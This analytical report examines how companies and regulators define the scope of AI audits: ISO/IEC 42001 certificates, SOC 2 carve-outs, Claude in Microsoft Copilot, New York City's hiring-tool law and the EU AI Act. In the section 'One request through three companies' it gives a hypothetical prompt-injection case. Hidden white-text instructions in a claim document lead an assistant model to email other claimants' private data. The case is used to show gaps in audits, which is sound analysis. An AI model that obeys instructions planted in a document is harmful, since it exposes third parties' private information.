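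None of this is as misleading as HireVue's press release. AWS named the four services its certificate covers in its announcement, and OpenAI puts its scope beside its badge, so both do fairly well on the disclosure test. Anthropic does worse because it published no scope in its announcement or on its help page. But none of the four companies publicly lists the significant systems it left out, which a reader would need to know to apply the risk test.

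Getting the certificate takes some effort. AWS provides it through a console that customers sign in to, Microsoft keeps certificates and audit reports on its Service Trust Portal, and Anthropic invites readers to request copies of its compliance documents. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, anyone can also ask the certifier for a client's scope, and the certifier should normally provide it. A corporate buyer with a procurement team can manage these steps easily, but journalists and members of the public are less likely to try and may not know they have the right to ask for the scope.

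Some of this secrecy is legitimate, since an audit report may describe security measures that would interest an attacker. But that reason hardly applies to the scope statement, which is usually a sentence or two. A company could publish the statement wherever it shows the badge and keep the rest of the report behind a login.

Nothing in these public documents shows that any of the four companies chose its scope to avoid an unwelcome result. Microsoft has widened its coverage, and OpenAI chose a broader scope for AI than for information security. The arrangement itself is still weak, because a company that left out its riskiest system could publish a very similar announcement.

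### Why the EU asked for a separate standard

The EU decided not to build its own rules on ISO/IEC 42001. Its AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring or critical infrastructure, to have a quality management system. In May 2023 the European Commission asked the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards that would help companies comply. Once the Commission has cited such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it has a presumption of conformity, so the authorities have to show that the company broke the rules.

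The European Commission generally prefers to use international standards, but its *General FAQ* explains that the "goals and definitions" of ISO/IEC 42001 are not aligned with the quality management system that the Act requires. CEN and CENELEC therefore wrote a new standard, known in draft as prEN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July 2026, and Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, records that it became applicable on 14 October after the Commission published its decision.

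*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Commission's research service, the JRC, gave fuller reasons. Existing international standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, whereas the Act is meant to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights. These aims can conflict. A bank might regard a biased lending model as a modest risk to its profits, even if the model seriously harms the people it wrongly rejects. The JRC also wanted standards to cover a product from its first design until after its release, instead of concentrating on the organisation behind it.

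A third reason is the discretion that the statement of applicability gives a company. Adam Leon Smith, a standards specialist, reports in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the new standard could not allow arbitrary decisions by the provider, such as selecting from the list of controls in ISO/IEC 42001. This problem is closely related to scope, but it concerns which controls a company applies to a system, not which systems it includes.

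Neither the Commission nor JRC gives self-defined scope as a reason for rejecting ISO/IEC 42001. The draft *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, which CEN and CENELEC circulated in October 2025, suggests that it wasn't a decisive reason. Clause 4.3 still has the provider determine which AI systems the management system covers, though the provider must take account of the legal requirements and each system's intended purpose in doing so.

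Leaving a system out has different consequences under the Act, though, because the legal duty doesn't depend on the scope statement. A provider that leaves a high-risk system out of its quality management system must still meet the Act's requirements for that system, and can't use the standard to show that it has. A company that leaves the same system out of its ISO/IEC 42001 scope breaks no rule and keeps its certificate. A provider under the Act has more to gain by influencing whether its system counts as high-risk, which depends heavily on the purpose the provider declares.

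The draft is also clearer about internal use and outsourced work, which companies might leave outside a boundary. Its examples of AI systems put into service include one that a company develops and uses internally, so a high-risk system isn't exempt merely because the company never sells it. A provider may outsource work but remains responsible for ensuring that the work complies.

Leon Smith explains that under the EU system, the provider can check its own quality management system for most high-risk systems, while an outside body checks it for certain biometric systems. This makes the EU system weaker in one respect, so a customer may still want to see an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from an independent auditor, as long as its scope includes the system the customer is buying.

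## Models from other companies inside a certified product

Many products run on other developers' AI models, so a customer can confirm that a certificate covers a product and still know little about the model inside it. In September 2025, Microsoft began offering Anthropic's Claude models alongside OpenAI's in Microsoft 365 Copilot, six months after it obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for the product. It has since brought most uses of Claude under its own contracts and data protection terms. Those terms cover what happens to customers' data, not whether the models are safe.

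### How Claude entered Copilot

At first, customers could use Claude in Researcher, a Copilot agent that writes reports, and in Copilot Studio. They had to opt in and accept Anthropic's terms. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Use of Anthropic AI Models Creates Concerns for Tenants*, Microsoft warned that Anthropic would process their data outside Microsoft's environments, where Microsoft's customer agreements, audit controls, compliance requirements and promises about where data stays would not apply. Office 365 for IT Pros thought only a few customers would opt in, partly because those who did would lose Microsoft's records of how their staff used Copilot.

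Fifteen weeks later, on 7 January 2026, Anthropic became a Microsoft subprocessor, a company that handles customers' data on Microsoft's behalf. itelio's *Anthropic models will be available by default in Copilot experiences*, a copy of Microsoft's notice to administrators, says that Microsoft's Product Terms and Data Protection Addendum would now apply to Claude in Copilot. Microsoft also extended its copyright commitment, under which it defends customers against certain claims.

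But the processing stayed outside the EU Data Boundary, Microsoft's commitment to store and process data within the EU and the European Free Trade Association (EFTA), which includes Switzerland and Norway. *M365 Copilot Adds Choice (and Risk) with Anthropic's Claude* (Berry, 2026) traced the data from Microsoft's cloud to Anthropic's servers in Amazon or Google data centres, mainly in the United States. Microsoft therefore left Claude off by default in the EU, EFTA and the UK, though it switched Claude on by default for most commercial customers.

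The Office apps were an exception. Microsoft had a separate setting for Claude in Excel and PowerPoint, which was on by default for European and British organisations that set up their accounts after 25 March 2026. A new customer in Paris could therefore be using Claude in a spreadsheet, with data still leaving the EU boundary, without anyone there having chosen it.

Microsoft is changing the European arrangements again. In *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary* (2026), Charles Lamanna, the Microsoft executive in charge of Copilot, announced on 5 November that Claude's processing for EU and EFTA customers would move inside the EU Data Boundary by the end of the year. He described the Claude setting as off by default in those countries, but Topedia Blog's *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (2026) reports that Microsoft will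 switch it on from 9 December for every EU and EFTA organisation that has not made a choice. According to erik365.blog's *Microsoft Claude Models Move to EU Data Boundary in 2026* (2026), organisations that had allowed Claude only in the Office apps will also get it everywhere unless they object.

Constantin (2026), in *Claude goes on by default for UK Copilot users from 9 December*, reported that Anthropic will process UK customers' data in the United States because the EU Data Boundary doesn't cover the UK.

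Anthropic's more advanced models, such as Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, still work much as Claude did in September 2025. Anthropic keeps the data under its own terms, and the models are off by default everywhere. Cyberdine Systems' *Copilot* lists retention periods of up to 30 days for ordinary prompts and answers, two years for content that Anthropic's misuse checks flag, and seven years for the scores from those checks. Microsoft offers Fable 5 as a preview model, a category it does not recommend for production use. Hale's *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns* (2026) reports that Microsoft also limited its own employees' use of the model because of the retention rules.

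| Arrangement | Whose data terms apply | Inside the EU Data Boundary | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude from September 2025 | Anthropic's | No | Off |
| Claude from 7 January 2026 | Microsoft's | No | On for most customers, mostly off in the EU, EFTA and UK |
| Claude in the EU and EFTA, as planned for December 2026 | Microsoft's | Yes | On |
| Claude in the UK, as planned for December 2026 | Microsoft's | No | On |
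| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic's | No | Off |

### Data protection and model safety

Before a supplier can handle customers' data, it must meet Microsoft's security, privacy and compliance requirements and accept contractual oversight. Microsoft then monitors whether the supplier complies. These checks help prevent leaks and misuse of data. But Microsoft's overview of its AI subprocessors does not mention any test of how a supplier's model behaves, such as whether it gives dangerous advice or takes actions nobody asked for.

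Microsoft may well run such tests while it develops Copilot, and Anthropic tests its own models. But a customer who relies on Copilot's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate wants to know what the certifier examined. The original audit took place before Claude was added to Copilot. By the next audit, in March 2026, Anthropic had become a subprocessor, and the auditors could have asked how Microsoft chooses and monitors it, because the standard includes a control on suppliers. Customers can't tell whether the auditors asked, because Microsoft's public scope lists products and not the models inside them. Even a thorough answer would have described Microsoft's procedures without showing how Claude behaves.

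This matters more as Copilot does more on its own. Copilot Cowork carries out tasks in Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft apps. Berry found that it used Claude, offered no choice of model, and did not work if an organisation had switched Anthropic off. A mistake by the model could therefore lead to a wrong email or a deleted file, and promises about data storage would not prevent that. In Researcher, Microsoft can have one model write a report and another improve it, so the quality of a single answer can depend on two developers.

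Microsoft does fairly well on the disclosure test, at least for data. It warned customers plainly about the first arrangement and replaced it with a more protective one within four months. Nothing suggests that it added Claude to get around its certificate. However, customers can easily mistake "enterprise-grade" commitments about data for a finding about the whole model.

A buyer can insist on an assessment first, as US government customers do. When Anthropic became a subprocessor, Microsoft could not offer Claude in its US government clouds because the models there lacked certification under FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services. FedRAMP is mainly about security, so it would not settle whether a model is safe either. But it requires the supplier to get approval before anyone uses the service, whereas British companies have Claude switched on by default.

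### The exclusion of Bedrock Marketplace

AWS's certificates cover Amazon Bedrock but exclude its Marketplace, a catalogue of additional models, many from other developers. AWS's *ISO and CSA STAR Certified*, a list of certified services dated 1 June 2026, includes the entry "Amazon Bedrock [excludes amazon Bedrock Marketplace]". A company that builds a product on a Marketplace model can truthfully say that it uses Bedrock and that Bedrock is certified, but the certificates don't cover the part it uses.

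The list covers ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, and related certificates for areas such as cloud privacy, business continuity and quality management. It does not name ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, so the Marketplace's exclusion from the list is not evidence that AWS's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which covers Bedrock, also excludes it. Customers could easily confuse the scopes of these certificates, because AWS ended its ISO/IEC 42001 audit announcement by directing readers to this list for the services certified "under ISO and CSA STAR". Someone who followed the link could conclude that well over a hundred services had passed an AI audit, when AWS had announced four.

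AWS doesn't explain the exclusion in the list. A plausible reason is that it has less control over models from many outside companies than over its own infrastructure. The certificates similarly leave out the public and vendor workforces for Amazon Augmented AI, a service that sends some AI results to people for checking. AWS also excludes the Marketplace from its list for IRAP, the Australian government's security assessment programme.

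The list has a better format than most scope statements. Every feature of a listed service is in scope unless AWS names it as an exclusion beside that service, so a customer can see what is missing without knowing AWS's whole catalogue. If Microsoft used the same format for Copilot, it would have to state whether Claude was in scope.

### How SOC 2 reports treat suppliers

Security auditors have a formal way to leave a supplier out of a report. In a SOC 2 report, an accountant gives an opinion on a service company's controls, the safeguards and procedures it uses to keep customers' data secure. The company can also include related topics such as confidentiality and privacy. If it depends on a supplier, such as a cloud host, the report can handle that supplier's controls in two ways.

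Under the **inclusive method**, the auditor tests controls at both the company and its supplier and gives one opinion that covers both, as Compass IT Compliance's *Subservice Organizations in SOC Reports* explains. Under the **carve-out method**, the report describes the supplier's service, but the auditor does not examine the supplier's controls. According to Schneider Downs' *How Subservice Organizations Are Presented in SOC Reports*, the company must instead list the types of control it expects the supplier to have. Under either method, the company must also list the controls it expects its customers to operate, such as removing the accounts of staff who leave.

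The company's management picks the method, according to an appendix to a witness statement published by the US Department of Labor (2022). Lorraine notes in *Complementary Subservice Organization Controls*, a guide for companies preparing a report, that the inclusive method is uncommon. One reason is that suppliers have to cooperate. Schellman, an audit firm, tells clients to use a carve-out unless they're sure the supplier will cooperate fully. Linford & Co, another audit firm, describes a financial technology start-up that wanted an inclusive report but had to switch to a carve-out partway through because its cloud provider didn't support testing by outsiders. The start-up also had to strengthen its own monitoring of the provider.

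A careful reader of a carve-out learns which supplier is excluded and what the company assumes about it, but gets no evidence that the assumption is true.

Accountants also offer a separate examination of a company's whole cybersecurity programme. In this examination, management is responsible for all the controls and doesn't get the same choice between methods, according to the US Department of Labor appendix. Management can still reduce the scope by limiting the examination to one system or business unit.

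### One request through three companies

Suppose an insurer buys an AI assistant that reads claims and replies to customers. A software company makes the application, a cloud company hosts it and connects it to a model, and a third company develops and runs the model. All three have clean SOC 2 reports. The software company's report excludes the cloud host's controls, and the host's report excludes the model developer's.

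An employee asks the assistant to summarise a claim and email the claimant. The claimant has hidden an instruction in the document, in white text, for any AI that reads it to attach other people's claims to the reply. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

The application confirms that the employee has logged in and may open the document. It sends the document to the host, which encrypts it, keeps it apart from other customers' data and passes it to the model. The model follows the hidden instruction and requests the other claims from the application. The application checks the employee's permissions again, finds that they cover those claims, and sends the email.

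| Company | Controls its auditor tested | Who it expects to block hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Software company | Log-in and file permissions | The cloud host |
| Cloud host | Encryption and separation of customers' data | The model developer |
| Model developer | Staff access to data and deletion of old data | Its customers, before they send a document |

Every control that an auditor tested worked, but nobody tested a control for blocking hidden instructions because each company expected another to have one. The model developer expected the host and the software company to block them, which made the assumptions across the reports circular. The clean reports would all be accurate, even though the insurer had sent private medical details to a stranger.

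An inclusive report would make the gap easier to find, because a single auditor would have to ask which of the three companies blocks hidden instructions and could not accept "one of the others" as an answer. The auditor might still miss the gap by not thinking to ask about prompt injection at all.

### Joining separate reports into a chain

Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a product is fully credible only if someone has audited the model too, but their argument doesn't require the buyer to audit the model. An ordinary buyer can't do so. The insurer has no power to demand access, and a developer with thousands of customers could not let each of them send in auditors, some of whom might see other customers' data or the model's code. It is much cheaper for the developer to commission one audit and give the report to every customer.

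This defence of separate reports is good in the insurer's case but weaker for a buyer as large as Microsoft. Microsoft brought Anthropic under its own data terms in fifteen weeks, and could presumably negotiate for evidence about model safety too. However, it accepted Anthropic's terms for Fable 5, which suggests that its influence has limits.

Separate reports can replace a single audit only if their scopes match. The developer's report has to cover the same model and service that the application uses, so a report on its consumer chatbot would be of little help to the insurer. It also has to address the same risk, since reports on data security can't support a claim that the assistant gives sound medical advice. Copilot customers can't tell from the companies' public descriptions whether the scopes of Microsoft's and Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificates match, because neither description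 is detailed enough.

The reports also have to cover the same dates. Suppose the software company's report covers January to December 2025, the host's covers October 2024 to September 2025, and the developer's covers April 2024 to March 2025. All three overlap only from January to March 2025. For the other nine months of the software company's year, at least one link in the chain is untested. Companies often fill such gaps with a "bridge letter", in which management states that nothing important has changed since the last report. Open Exam Prep's *Service Organizations, SOC Reports, and CUECs*, a study guide for accountants, warns that such a letter is not audit evidence and is generally insufficient on its own. It is especially weak for an AI model, which the developer might have replaced since the last report. Microsoft, for example, tells customers that preview models can change or disappear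 without notice.

Finally, if one company expects another to carry out a control, the other company's auditor must have tested that control. Schellman advises companies to check whether a supplier's auditor gave an unqualified opinion, whether the auditor found any failures that affect their own service, and whether they are carrying out the controls that the supplier expects of them. In the insurer's case, the last check would have shown the software company that the developer expected customers to remove hidden instructions, and that it had no control for doing so.

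The software company is better placed to do this matching than the insurer, because it chose the suppliers and knows which of their services it uses. Its auditor could test whether it had done so without access to the host or the developer. A table in the software company's report would be enough to show the result, listing each assumed control beside the report and date of its test. In this case, the table would have listed no test for the control on hidden instructions.

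## New York City's hiring algorithm law and employers who exempt themselves

Certification under ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary, whereas New York City requires employers to have some of their hiring software audited every year. But employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, and they don't have to tell anyone if they conclude that it doesn't.

The City Council passed the law in November 2021, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. According to Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded, no other jurisdiction had yet required bias audits of commercial algorithms.

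### What the law requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to "automated employment decision tools", which are programs that use machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to produce a simple output, such as a score or a recommendation, and that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion. An employer may use such a tool for jobs in the city only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year.

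The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. If the tool gives scores instead, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median. A group's impact ratio is its rate divided by the highest group's rate. In one of the city's made-up examples, Hispanic men have the highest rate, with 75% scoring above the median for "culture fit". The rate for Asian women is 25%, so their impact ratio is 0.33.

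American employers usually try to keep this ratio above 0.8, because under a federal rule of thumb a lower figure suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could keep using the culture-fit tool without breaking this law, although it might be breaking others.

The employer must publish a summary of the audit on its website, including the number of applicants, the selection rates and the impact ratios. It must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Fines are at most $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. The employer has these duties even if it rents the software from a vendor that knows far more about how it works.

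### How the same software can be inside or outside the law

The 2021 law didn't define "substantially assist or replace". In DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the department limited the phrase to three situations:

- The employer relies on the tool's output alone.
- The employer gives the output more weight than any other criterion.
- The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors, including a human decision.

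Suppose two employers use the same software to score applicants out of 10, and a recruiter at each rates applicants' experience and writing out of 10. The first employer gives the software score 40% of the weight and each human rating 30%, so the law covers it. The second gives the software score 30% and each human rating 35%, so it does not meet the second condition.

| | Applicant X | Applicant Y |
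|---|---|---|
| Software's score | 9 | 3 |
| Recruiter's rating for experience | 7 | 8 |
| Recruiter's rating for writing | 7 | 8 |
| Total at the first employer | 7.8 | 6.0 |
| Total at the second employer | 7.6 | 6.5 |

Both recruiters preferred Y, but X ranks above Y at both employers because the software's scores vary far more than the recruiters' ratings. The second employer may therefore owe its applicants no audit, even though the software determined the result. DCWP could argue that the employer used the score to overrule the recruiter, which would meet the third condition. The employer could reply that the recruiter only entered two ratings and never reached a conclusion.

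Many employers probably have no written weights. A recruiter who looks at a score and a résumé together may not know how much the score influenced them, so it is hard to disprove an employer's claim that a person decides. That claim doesn't always exempt the employer. In an example from DCWP's rule, an employer that uses software only to screen résumés and schedule interviews still needs an audit, even though the software doesn't make the final hiring decision. But an employer may be exempt if a person considers the score at every stage and gives it no more weight than anything else.

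The employer can also use the software before people apply. The City of New York explains in its FAQ that the law protects only people who have applied for a specific position, so it doesn't cover searching a résumé bank or inviting people to apply. Someone the software never recommends inviting has no right to an audit or a notice.

A narrow definition has some merit because it gives employers a reason to rely less on software. An employer that reduces a score's influence has changed how it treats applicants, so it isn't gaming the scope as it would be if it only rewrote its description of the process.

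### Searching 391 employers' websites

Wright and colleagues recruited 155 students from a class at Cornell University to look for audits and notices as a job applicant would. The researchers drew 391 employers at random from a list of mostly companies that had recently hired Cornell graduates, plus leading internship providers. The students searched between 24 October and 9 November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked the students' findings and wrote to employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

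| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| **All** | **391** | **18** | **13** |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. The sample leans towards professional jobs, so the figures may differ for shops or warehouses. Also, students who didn't submit applications couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants.

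Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them, two supplied audits, and one had stopped using automated hiring tools for jobs in New York but still used them elsewhere. Some employers stated on their websites that they did not rely "solely" on automated tools. That alone does not exempt them, because the law also covers a tool that counts for more than any other factor.

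### Why a missing audit doesn't prove a violation

Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no audit and can't tell whether there should have been one. They list seven possible explanations, which have different legal consequences under the city's rule.

| Why an outsider finds nothing | Has the employer broken the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no covered tool | No |
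| It doesn't know about the law | Yes, if its tool is covered |
| It has judged itself exempt | Only if it judged wrongly |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It has an audit but is withholding it | Yes |
| It sends notices by email or post | No, but it must still publish the audit |
| It has posted the documents somewhere obscure | Possibly, because the rule requires "clear and conspicuous" posting |

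The study therefore can't establish a compliance rate. If 20 of the 267 employers with jobs in the city used covered tools, 14 audits would suggest that 70% complied. If 200 did, the figure would be 7%. The 14 may also include employers with no duty to publish, since one employer in the study posted an audit with a long disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered.

Some employers appear not to have published audits only because they posted them where they are hard to find. Fleischer-Black reported in *NYC AI Audit Law* in September 2023 that tips and searches had uncovered five companies' results, although Wright's team had already found 14 employers' audits by early August.

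### The state's audit of the city

The New York State Comptroller audited how DCWP enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025, and published the results in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller judged the enforcement "ineffective". DCWP had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies. State auditors reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential problems, with matters such as the independence of the companies' auditors, the data and the public posting.

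But all 32 companies had already posted something. The gap between one problem and 17 shows how poorly DCWP checked these companies, but it isn't evidence about employers that posted nothing.

DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find the rest, and Hoodline (2026), a local news site, reports that it received only two about hiring tools in that period. The city's hotline misdirected 75% of the auditors' test calls. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* (Timko and Schmidt) adds that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer. A better hotline wouldn't solve the underlying problem, because applicants normally learn about a tool from the employer's notice. The city asks complainants for the tool's name and type, but an employer that considers itself exempt has no duty to tell applicants either one.

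DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, which is weak reassurance because the law lets employers exempt themselves without leaving any evidence. According to Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits, DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to track complaints, consult the city's technology office and ask for demonstrations of tools. But it declined, at least in part, to research why complaints were so rare, to look for violations that no one had complained about, or to investigate fully the problems the state had found.

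Wright and colleagues had written that the law gives DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller found that DCWP could do so and rarely did. The Comptroller's view fits the law better, because the law doesn't make enforcement depend on a complaint. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) also notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas. The city may therefore be able to get information that outsiders can't.

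The city has more capacity to enforce the law than it did during the audit. WilmerHale reports that Sam Levine, who became commissioner after the audit period, has a larger budget, more staff and a new research division. In October 2026, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* said his AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how these tools affect employees, and in May the Council received a bill to create an AI office with its own complaint portal. These changes could help the city find unaudited tools, but neither a study nor a complaint portal makes an employer explain why it considers itself exempt.

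### Other reasons for the low numbers

Perhaps few employers use covered tools. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that the law had deterred some employers from using them at all, even without enforcement. Surveys cited by Wright and colleagues suggest that AI is common in recruitment, but nobody has reliable figures on how many employers use it in one of the three ways the rule covers. The 23 employers that claimed exemption may all have been right. They also chose to reply, and an employer that knew it was breaking the law had little reason to do so.

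Some employers are probably withholding poor results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold. Several of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down an audit with low ratios before the students began. It may have stopped using the tool, but it didn't answer the researchers. Vendors may also have adjusted their products to pass, which could explain the good results even if no employer hid bad ones.

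Withholding audit results can make financial sense. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year and note that a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more. A lawyer may therefore advise risking the fine rather than publishing evidence that plaintiffs could use. Part of the legal risk may be shrinking. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, reports that a federal memo in June argued against enforcement based on unequal outcomes, though applicants can still sue.

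An employer that decides it is exempt before auditing its tool has no poor result to withhold. Morgan Lewis' *New York City Issues Final Rule on AI Bias Law* (2023) advised employers to determine whether the law covered their tools before arranging an audit. This is sensible, since nobody should pay for an audit they don't need, but it means the employer decides whether it is covered before anyone has measured the tool's effects. An employer that changed its mind about coverage after seeing a bad result would fail the timing test, but outsiders couldn't distinguish the two cases because neither employer would have posted an audit on its website.

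Weak enforcement explains why employers could safely ignore the law, but it explains the students' findings less fully. The students searched four months after enforcement began, when employers couldn't yet know how few complaints DCWP would receive or how lightly it would check. Weak enforcement better explains why a covered employer might have stayed silent since then. Self-exemption best fits the employers' replies, but the evidence doesn't show how many of those exemptions were justified.

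### What a filed exemption would reveal

The city could require any employer that scores applicants with software but has no audit to file its reasons for not having one. The employer would name the product and the hiring stage, describe how recruiters weigh the output, and explain why none of the three conditions applies. The EU AI Act similarly requires some providers to document why their systems aren't high-risk.

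Suppose that 100 of the 253 employers with jobs in the city but no posted audit filed exemptions. DCWP could compare employers that use the same product and ask why one had an audit and another did not. It could also check each signed statement against hiring records. If an employer claimed that the score was a minor factor but had rejected 97 of its 100 lowest-scoring applicants, DCWP would have reason to ask for an explanation. The pattern wouldn't prove that the claim was false, because a recruiter might have rejected the same people without seeing the scores.

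DCWP still couldn't tell which of the other 153 employers had no software and which had ignored the law, because neither group would file anything. To find out, the city would need to make every employer above a certain size file, even if they only ticked a box marked "no such tool". If another 100 ticked it, DCWP would have 53 employers left to contact instead of 253. The form would be little work for an employer with no software, but lawyers would soon write standard wording for the exemptions, and the department would need staff to check a sample of the claims.

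Wright and colleagues want to remove most of the discretion. They suggest covering any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it, and collecting the audits in one public place. Both employers in the example would then need an audit. So would an employer whose recruiters ignore the score, although it could avoid the expense of an audit by switching the software off.

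## Intended purpose and downstream use under the EU AI Act

Whether New York City's law covers a hiring tool depends on how much weight the employer gives its score. The EU's AI Act instead classifies most systems by the purpose declared by their provider, the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name. Two providers could sell the same software for different purposes, and only one of them would face the rules for high-risk AI, even if their customers used both products in the same way.

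### The rules in force in late 2026

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act on 27 July 2026 and postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems.

| Rules | Original start date | Current start date |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
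| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Parliament and Council explained that technical standards were late and that many national authorities were not ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, last updated in October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems had been published by then, the quality management standard formerly known as prEN 18286. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that more than 110 businesses lobbied for a two-year pause, and they got a 16-month delay for Annex III. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argued that the Act demands too much of high-risk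 systems and that the Omnibus only postponed those demands.

A grace period makes the start dates especially important. If a provider first sells a CV-ranking system to a private employer on 1 December 2027, it can keep selling the same type and model indefinitely without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A rival that launches a day later must comply at once. Only systems meant for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030. The grace period spares companies from withdrawing products that already work, but it also encourages them to launch just before the requirements take effect and to describe every later update as minor.

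No provider has yet had to classify a system under these rules, so no study comparable to the Cornell students' search shows how companies behave. The available evidence is the law and the European Commission's interpretation of it.

### How a declared purpose makes a system high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk because it is a product that needs an outside safety check under EU law, or a safety component of one. It can also be high-risk because its purpose appears in Annex III, which lists particular uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The list includes scoring the creditworthiness of people but not of companies.

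The Act defines intended purpose as "the use for which that system is intended by the provider". Authorities look for it in the provider's instructions, sales materials, public statements and technical documentation, so a provider can't declare one purpose in the manual and advertise another.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains how the Commission would apply the definition. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. Even the final version will not be legally binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

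On human involvement, the draft is much stricter than New York's rule. The Commission says that human involvement does not change a system's purpose, so a provider can't take an applicant-ranking tool out of Annex III by telling employers to have a recruiter make the decision. The New York employer that avoided an audit by giving the score 30% of the weight would not have taken the tool out of Annex III by doing so.

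The Omnibus gave providers' intentions more influence over whether AI in a product counts as a safety component. Under the new definition, AI that serves only convenience or efficiency is not a safety component, so a boiler manufacturer could try to avoid the classification by saying that its AI only saves gas. But if a malfunction could endanger health, the AI is a safety component whatever the manufacturer intended. Annex III has no general rule that overrides the provider's intentions in this way.

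### When customers ignore the terms of service

Declared purpose is hardest to apply to a general-purpose system such as a chatbot, which can draft a birthday message or rank 500 job applicants. If the provider forbids ranking applicants and some employers do it anyway, the result under the draft depends on how consistently the provider excluded that use.

| What the provider does | Is its chatbot high-risk? | Who is the provider of the system that ranks applicants? |
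|---|---|---|
| Sells it for all kinds of tasks and excludes none | Yes | The original provider |
| Forbids ranking applicants in its terms but advertises the chatbot to recruiters for that purpose | Yes | The original provider |
| Forbids ranking applicants clearly in all its materials | No | The employer that ranks them anyway |

DLA Piper (2026) advises companies that the user of a tool such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot defines its intended purpose, and so may take on a provider's duties. This is right for the last row but wrong for the others, because the Commission's draft would hold providers responsible for high-risk uses they promoted or failed to exclude. The firm also points its clients to that part of the draft.

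Under the draft's general principles, a provider is judged by what it publishes, regardless of whether it enforces its terms. A provider might know from its own records that thousands of employers rank applicants with its chatbot. Even if an authority argued that this use was foreseeable, the Act treats "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as outside the intended purpose. If all the provider's materials forbid the use, the provider has a good chance of keeping its chatbot out of the high-risk category while still earning subscription revenue from those employers.

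Many exclusions are still honest. A company that built an email-drafting tool and never tested it on job applicants is right to tell employers so. The risk test does little to identify honest exclusions, since a provider that excludes high-risk uses will always have excluded the riskier ones. A better test is how the provider responds when it learns that customers are ignoring the exclusion. It has narrowed its scope in good faith if it warns or suspends them, but not if it designs features for them.

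The EU has also written a rule that providers can't satisfy with terms of service alone. The Omnibus bans AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies to a provider that intends this use, and also to one whose system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images but lacks reasonable safeguards. Providers must allow for foreseeable misuse and correct misuse they observe. Parliament and Council list usage restrictions, filters, training the model to refuse, and abuse detection as possible safeguards, but the measures must demonstrably work.

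Annex III would be much harder to write this way. A chatbot can refuse to produce a nude image with few side effects, but it can't easily tell whether someone is comparing CVs to fill a job or to improve their own CV.

### The Article 6(3) exemption

A provider can still exempt a system with an Annex III purpose under Article 6(3) if the system meets one of four conditions. The Commission gives examples of where each condition applies and where it does not.

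| Condition | May be exempt | Not exempt on this ground |
|---|---|---|
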